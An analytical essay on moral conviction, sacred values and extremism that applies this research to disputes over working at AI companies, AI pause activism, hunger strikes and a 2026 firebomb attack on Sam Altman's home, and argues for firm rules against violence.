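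People are more likely to see their opinions as facts when they hold them with moral conviction. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) combines three studies of 21 issues and finds a correlation of 0.50 between moral conviction and thinking that one's position is objectively true, and of 0.44 between moral conviction and thinking that it applies everywhere. The first correlation is large for this kind of research, but it leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained.

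The review also links moral conviction to intolerance. Researchers in both the United States and China have found that people with stronger moral convictions about an issue want more distance from those who disagree. They even sit farther from such people, and they are less willing to compromise and think less of politicians who do. One study found no link between moral conviction and prejudice, but Skitka and colleagues reply that it didn't account for whether participants agreed with the people they were judging. This is a fair reply, since we wouldn't expect moral conviction to make people dislike their allies.

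Skitka and colleagues' most worrying conclusion is that people tolerate "nearly any means", including lying and violence, to reach an outcome they think morally right. Participants in one study read about a defendant who either died after a fair trial or was killed by vigilantes before the trial. Those who were sure the defendant was guilty thought the death equally fair in both cases. In another study, people who had just read about a legal decision that offended their moral convictions were more likely to steal the experimenter's pen.

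That conclusion seems exaggerated. Accepting the death of a man one believes to be a murderer is much less extreme than accepting any means, and stealing a pen is much less serious than violence. The conclusion also treats every moral conviction as being about outcomes, but people can have equally strong convictions about means, such as that a lynching is wrong whether or not the victim is guilty. Nussio (2025), in *How Moral Beliefs Influence Collective Violence. Evidence From Lynching in Mexico*, points out that avoiding harm is itself a common moral concern.

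### Who supports violence

If strict moral views lead to support for violence, the American abortion debate should be a good place to see it. Kertzer, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *If Abortions Aren't Safe, Neither Are You*, surveyed 3,000 Americans in July 2023 about 19 tactics that activists might use, from holding signs to firebombing clinics. The questions were split evenly between pro-choice and pro-life activists.

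Approval of violent or disruptive tactics was about 50 percentage points lower than approval of ordinary protest. People also approved more of activists on their own side, by 17 points for ordinary protest, 14 for harassment such as publishing someone's private details, and only 4 for violent or disruptive tactics.

Support for violence had little to do with which side people were on, how extreme their views were or how strongly they identified as pro-life or pro-choice. Knowing that someone wants to ban all abortions, or allow all of them, is therefore of very little help in predicting whether they would approve of firebombing a clinic. The best predictors were hostile sexism, which is the belief that women manipulate men and compete with them for power, and a general willingness to use violence in politics. The second explains little, since a person who thinks political violence is justified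 in general will probably think so about abortion too.

This finding and the 2007 experiments may both be right, because they concern different things. Kertzer and colleagues compared people with stronger and weaker views, while Ginges and colleagues tested how people react when someone offers to buy a sacred value. Absolutists could be no more violent than other people most of the time and still react badly to a bribe. The Israelis and Palestinians, unlike most Americans who argue about abortion, were also living through a war in which both sides were already killing people.

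Research on terrorism also links it to factors other than strictness. *Radicalization in Context* (2026), which covered more than 50 countries, found that people were more likely to justify terrorism if they faced material hardship or held authoritarian and exclusionary views. They were less likely to if they felt socially connected, in control of their lives and committed to democracy. These are correlations, and they varied from country to country.

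Strong moral convictions also lead people to help others. Hungarians with stronger moral convictions about a refugee crisis were more likely to volunteer in shelters and collect donations. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025) reviews evidence that convictions held as absolute and universal can lead to dogmatism, vigilantism and violence, but says they can also inspire a commitment to justice. How people act depends a great deal on what the conviction is about.

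### When one motive crowds out the rest

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski explains extremism without relying on moral rules. People normally have several needs, such as safety, comfort, friendship and self-respect, and each limits what they will do for the others. A man who wants to impress his friends won't usually risk his life to do it. Extremism begins when one need becomes so dominant that it suppresses the others, leaving the person willing to do things those needs would normally prevent. Kruglanski calls this "motivational imbalance", and applies it to crash dieters, extreme athletes and people who give up everything for humanitarian work, as well as to terrorists.

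He thinks the dominant need behind political violence is usually for significance, the sense that one matters. Someone who feels humiliated may look for a way to regain that sense. They are more likely to turn to violence if they also believe a story in which violence earns respect, and belong to a group that believes it too.

This helps explain why so few people with sacred values are violent. A settler may believe that God gave the land to the Jewish people and that nobody may ever give it away, while also caring about his children, his job and the commandment not to murder. His belief allows no exceptions, but it doesn't displace his other concerns. And a man with no absolute rules could become so obsessed with his country's glory that he would kill for it. Kruglanski's account therefore gives little reason to treat strictness by itself as a warning sign.

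The theory's weakness is that it is hard to tell whether one motive has crowded out the others except by looking at what the person does. If we infer from a suicide bombing that the bomber's need for significance was dominant, the theory hasn't explained the bombing. Researchers can avoid this by measuring people's motives first and seeing what they do later, but that is difficult with something as rare as terrorism.

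### Keeping the land and attacking people

The settlers' rule was that the Jewish people may never give up any part of the land. Taken literally, it forbids only giving land up, so a settler can follow it without hurting anyone, by voting against every peace deal and refusing to leave home. It leads to violence only if the settler treats keeping the land as a goal that permits almost any means, as Wheeler's League treated ridding the country of drink. The survey question used to identify absolutists didn't distinguish between these two attitudes, so some absolutists may have been willing to kill for the land, and others only to refuse to sign it away.

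The experiments also did not include people whose sacred value was a rule against violence. A Jehovah's Witness would probably be as offended by an offer of $1 billion to join an army as the settlers were by $1 billion for the West Bank, but the offer would be unlikely to make the Witness more willing to attack somebody. Refusing to name a price can also be admirable. Most people would be disgusted by an offer to buy their child, and more disgusted by a higher offer.

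The experiments also measured survey answers, and saying that one would support violent resistance is much easier than taking part in it. Ginges and Atran write that sacred causes move only "some (usually small)" segment of a population to commit violence. Nearly half of the settlers and most of the Palestinians in the 2007 surveys had a sacred value, but very few people in either population ever attack anyone.

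By some definitions, the refugees who said that nobody may ever give up the right of return weren't extreme, because they were a large majority of those surveyed. Feeling joy at a suicide bombing, however, is a sign of extremism in two of Cassam's senses, because it endorses extreme methods and shows indifference to the victims. But the refugees were less likely to feel this joy when a deal included a symbolic concession from Israel, even though it still required them to give up something they had said they would never trade.

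## Whether it is wrong to work for an AI company

People who think artificial intelligence may cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, disagree about how to prevent it. Some work with the AI companies they consider most careful. Others want governments to pause or ban development, and some of them doubt that any good an employee could do would justify working for an AI company.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worries about extinction and favours restraint in developing AI, left a charitable funder in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He explains his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Groups on the other side include PauseAI, which wants development halted, and Stop AI. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), people worried about AI safety have traditionally worked with companies and think tanks,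 but Stop AI favours non-violent civil disobedience.

In *What Deontological Bars?* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says that each camp suspects the other of breaking a "deontological bar", a hard rule that good expected results do not override. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development suspect there is a bar against supporting companies that are racing to build something that could end the world. Some people who work with the companies suspect there is one against certain kinds of mass activism. A movement large enough to win elections would need crude slogans and unsavoury allies, and it might attract violent people.

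### Why someone who cares about results might want a bar

Alexander's example of a prohibition is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. He gives two reasons to follow it even when a bad leader's policies can kill thousands of people and killing the leader might seem to save lives.

One reason for strict moral rules is that people misjudge the results of breaking them. Suppose 100 people are each sure that killing some leader would save 1,000 lives. Ten are right, and the other 90 would set off turmoil that kills 1,000 people. If they all act, they save 10,000 lives and cause 90,000 deaths. The ten can't know that they are the ones who are right, because the other 90 feel just as sure.

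The other reason is what happens if everyone makes exceptions. Any leader has at least one armed citizen who considers them a disaster. If people tried to kill leaders whenever they felt sure enough, every leader would face constant attempts, and the country would fall apart or become a police state. So even someone who really can foresee a good result should keep to the rule, because an exception for brilliant forecasters would also be used by everyone who wrongly thinks they are one.

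Both reasons appeal to consequences, so a critic could say this is only careful consequentialism. That seems right about the first reason, which just corrects an overconfident estimate. The second goes further, because it is a reason to refuse even when the estimate is correct. It is less clear whether these rules are absolute. Alexander wonders whether a forbidden act might become permissible if the losses from refusing were large enough, and doesn't know how large they would have to be.

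### An 80% risk against a 90% risk

Alexander imagines one company whose product has a 90% chance of ending the world and another whose product has an 80% chance of taking it over. We can treat both outcomes as the same disaster and suppose that one of the companies will finish its product first unless governments halt development.

Someone who weighs outcomes would prefer an 80% risk to a 90% risk, but that doesn't settle whether to join the more careful company. A new employee might help it win the race, but might also make a halt less likely by speeding up the race or making the industry look respectable. The table uses invented figures for both effects and assumes that a halt removes the risk.

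| Situation | Chance of a halt | Careful company's chance of winning without a halt | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 50% | 76.5% |
| Careful company gains ground | 10% | 60% | 75.6% |
| Careful company gains ground, but a halt becomes less likely | 8% | 60% | 77.3% |
| Halt becomes more likely | 12% | 50% | 74.8% |

With these figures, raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point does as much good as raising the careful company's chance of winning by about nine. Someone who weighs outcomes could therefore favour joining the careful company if a halt is out of the question, but campaigning for a halt looks much better if one is within reach. The employee might also make the careful company's product safer, which would count in favour of joining.

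Someone with a rule against helping to build anything that could well kill everyone looks at the 80% risk and ignores the ten-point gap between the companies. If their risk threshold is 1%, the rule forbids them to work for either company. It also forbids them to work for a company with a 2% risk whose only rival has a 99% risk, even if their help would decide which one wins. Following the rule would then have a terrible result, because the more dangerous company would win. However, an engineer doesn't have to choose between the two companies, since there are other jobs.

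Alexander mentions a Twitter poll that asked people whether they would become a concentration camp guard if they could get away with being only 90% as brutal as the average guard. If the average guard beats 100 prisoners, this one beats 90, so ten are better off. Anyone who would still refuse the job accepts some moral bar that holds even when crossing it would reduce harm. But the comparison is harsh on AI employees. The guard's harm is intentional and certain, while the employee adds to the risk of a disaster and hopes it never happens. Anscombe's ban on intentional killing would not cover the employee's work, although she also thought that people who are careless about an unintended death can be guilty of murder.

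### When other people have already broken the rule

Alexander looks for a general test of which moral prohibitions hold. He first considers the rule that people should act only in ways that would be good if everyone did the same. This forbids assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army, because a world without armies would be better. He then tries "don't be the first to break a norm that generally works". This allows Ukraine to keep its army, but it also allows a blogger to mislead readers for the sake of a good charity, since plenty of people online already mislead theirs.

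His final version forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that following it means cooperating with an enemy who won't cooperate in return. Ukraine may keep its army because disarming would leave it defenceless, but the blogger has to stay honest because an honest blogger can survive other bloggers' lies.

When Alexander applies this to AI, he says the norm against supporting AI companies is thoroughly broken, since they have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Under the final version of his rule, a broken norm isn't enough, because otherwise the blogger could mislead people too. It must also be true that refusing to break the norm would let someone worse win. An engineer who refuses to work for the most careful company may be like a country that disarms beside a hostile neighbour, or like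 an honest blogger who loses a few subscribers. Which comparison is better depends mostly on whether a reckless company would win if careful people stayed out. Alexander also notices that his reasoning would let someone take the camp guard's job, and he doesn't find a way to forbid this while still allowing Ukraine to have an army.

He finds no working norm against mass politics either. He suggests that a campaign should perhaps behave no worse than average, or no worse than its opponents, and concludes that neither camp falls below the standard that applies to it.

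Some activists complained that the essay treats unequal things as equal. In their view, helping to build something that may kill everyone is an obvious evil, while sharing a platform with distasteful people to prevent it is not. An activist from PauseAI US also rejected Alexander's claim that peaceful groups spend inordinate resources keeping violent people out. The activist said the group tells such people to go away, which takes a tiny share of its effort.

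If the risk is anything like 80%, the activists are right about the size of the two wrongs. But Alexander doesn't say that the wrongs are equally serious, and a campaign that goes badly could also have terrible results. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a poorly run popular movement could ruin experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the greater danger is staying out of politics, because Congress will listen to whoever turns up.

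### Whether the bar depends on what the employee believes

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that the rule against working for an AI company applies only to people who think their employer is likely to cause great harm. Its example is a company that uses AI to help puppies, which nobody thinks it is wrong to work for. Similarly, activists break a rule against stirring up violence only if they think their campaign is likely to lead to it. A critic who thinks an employee has misjudged the danger should say so, instead of accusing them of breaking a rule that applies only to people who share the critic's beliefs.

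One commenter objected that rules are meant to coordinate people who disagree, so a rule has to bind even those who think it gives the wrong answer. Another said that "thou shalt not kill" is useful because it is short, and that a version full of qualifications would be almost worthless for holding a community together. The author replied that many ordinary rules already refer to a person's state of mind. A house rule against smashing glasses on purpose applies to every guest, but a guest who drops one by accident doesn't break it.

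AI employees and their critics disagree about a risk, and hardly anyone accuses the employees of wanting a disaster, so the glass is not a very good comparison. The critics have in mind something more like a guest who juggles the glasses, confident of not dropping any, and most hosts would tell that guest to stop.

If the bar depends on belief and everyone follows the rule, the companies would also end up employing only people who weren't worried. Suppose the risk threshold is 1%. An engineer who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% may stay, while a colleague who thinks it is 20% has to resign. The rule would also reward employees for not looking into the danger. Commenters on the 2026 post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* cite the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding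 it. Campaigners have incentives too, and the post itself points out that dramatic stories about enemies attract attention.

It also matters whether the bar depends on a person's belief about the industry or about their own job. One Anthropic employee, who works on making models more capable, put the chance that this work is a horrible mistake at about 25%, but thought that on balance it reduced the risk of extinction. This person believes that the industry is dangerous but not that their own job adds to the danger. The bar as the reply describes it would probably forbid the job, while a bar against making a catastrophe more likely might not.

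The reply is most convincing about blame, because how much to blame an employee depends on what they believe and how honestly they reached that belief. It is less convincing about whether anyone should do the work, since that depends on how dangerous the work really is.

### Demands, marches, hunger strikes and a firebomb

Asking for a halt is a political opinion, and some versions of it are quite modest. In March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, with between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Futurism reports that they then marched to OpenAI and to Elon Musk's xAI. Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, said that AI able to improve itself could lead to human extinction, and that the heads of the companies call the risk real. According to Transformer, the protesters wanted chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else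 paused too. No company would have to pause alone under that demand, so someone who works at one of them could support it.

Other protesters have gone further than lawful marches. Police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). AI researchers were among those protesting that day, according to Katsuyama (2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*).

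Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. His demands include that Anthropic stop work on AI that improves itself and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). He told Tom's Hardware (Ferreira, 2026) that it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to go on for more than 40 days. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he reached his tenth day on 2 December.

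Fasting on a pavement needn't break any law, but it is meant to put more pressure on a company than a march does. Cassam would probably call it an extreme method, as he does Bobby Sands's fast. It isn't violent, though, and the person most at risk is Callender. He is also more flexible than his demands suggest. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he set eight conditions and would stop if Anthropic's critics got any one of them. The main demand was a warning that "AI might kill everyone".

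In 2025, Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic, which may seem an odd target because it has a reputation for being careful. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* defended the choice on the grounds that many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments inside. Trazzi was fasting outside Google DeepMind in London at the time, and The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that he stopped on the advice of two doctors after fainting.

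Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The suspect had joined PauseAI's public forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), none contained an explicit call to violence, though the group's moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that both groups condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member.

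A firm rule against violence is especially useful to people who think extinction is likely, because it spares them from weighing harms and benefits using estimates that can easily mislead them. Someone who believes an attack would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million will expect it to save 8,000 lives, given a population of eight billion. Nobody can estimate such an effect to within one in a million, and the attack could easily make things worse. Research on protest tactics suggests that violence reduces support for a movement.

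Careless language is a harder problem for campaigners. Transformer reported that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' labs and burning them down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. The episode gives some support to the fear that mass campaigns are hard to control, although the organisation acted quickly.

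### Who gets called an extremist

After the attack, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The extremist label soon spread beyond the suspect. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports that Wired obtained from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and local intelligence centres. The reports show the agencies turning their attention to "anti-technology extremists", which Wired called a "worryingly broad category" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers*). Gizmodo worries that the category could give an administration friendly to the industry an excuse to monitor peaceful protests.

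The reports differ in whether they specify violence. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track Anti-Tech Extremism as AI Backlash Grows* quotes one from New York that warns of protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". The phrase "anti-technology extremists" leaves out the word "violent". Russia's parliament made a similar omission when it amended its extremism law in 2006, and prosecutors later used the law against people holding Bible meetings. Nothing comparable has happened to AI campaigners in the United States, but a police officer who reads that protests may turn into extremism has a reason to watch people who are only protesting.

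Some experts also blame the rhetoric of AI's promoters. They say that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*).

In Cassam's ideological sense, people who want to ban advanced AI forever are extremists, and so are people who want no limits on it. His psychological sense fits fewer people. One commenter on *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* wrote that no compromise was possible with people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity, and that those who won't stop are enemies. Another disliked calling people evil for assessing a risk differently. A person can refuse to compromise over human extinction without having a disturbed mind, but treating every employee as an enemy comes closer to the hatred of outsiders that Cassam describes. The first commenter's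 critics made a useful distinction between saying that people are doing something terrible and saying that they are the kind of people who do terrible things.

### How much of the quarrel is about facts

Of the four sources of disagreement in the abortion debate, disagreement about facts matters most here. The two camps disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whether careful employees make a company safer or only help it go faster, whether a treaty is achievable, and whether a popular movement would help to get one. The case for a bar on working for an AI company would disappear if everyone learned that the risk was one in a billion. If they instead learned that it was 80% and that mass resignations would bring about a halt, most people who joined a company to reduce the risk would have to leave.

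The answer depends somewhat on whom the rule protects. About 60 million people die each year, slightly under 1% of the world's population. Some people hope that advanced AI will cure most diseases and even ageing. Someone who shares this hope and counts only people alive today might accept delaying AI by a year only if the delay cut the risk of extinction by nearly a percentage point. If future generations count too, a far smaller reduction would be enough.

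The two camps can also agree on what the law should be. An employee may want a treaty that stops every AI company, including their own, and keep working there until one exists. This reverses the position of people who are personally opposed to abortion but would let others choose, since the employee does what they want the law to forbid.

A disagreement about exceptions appears only if both camps accept the same facts. They might agree that no halt is possible, that the careful company's risk is 80% and its rival's 90%, and that one more engineer would slightly improve the careful company's chances. The weigher would then take the job, and the person with a bar would still refuse. Few people in the actual dispute accept all of those facts, least of all the campaigners, who are calling for a halt.
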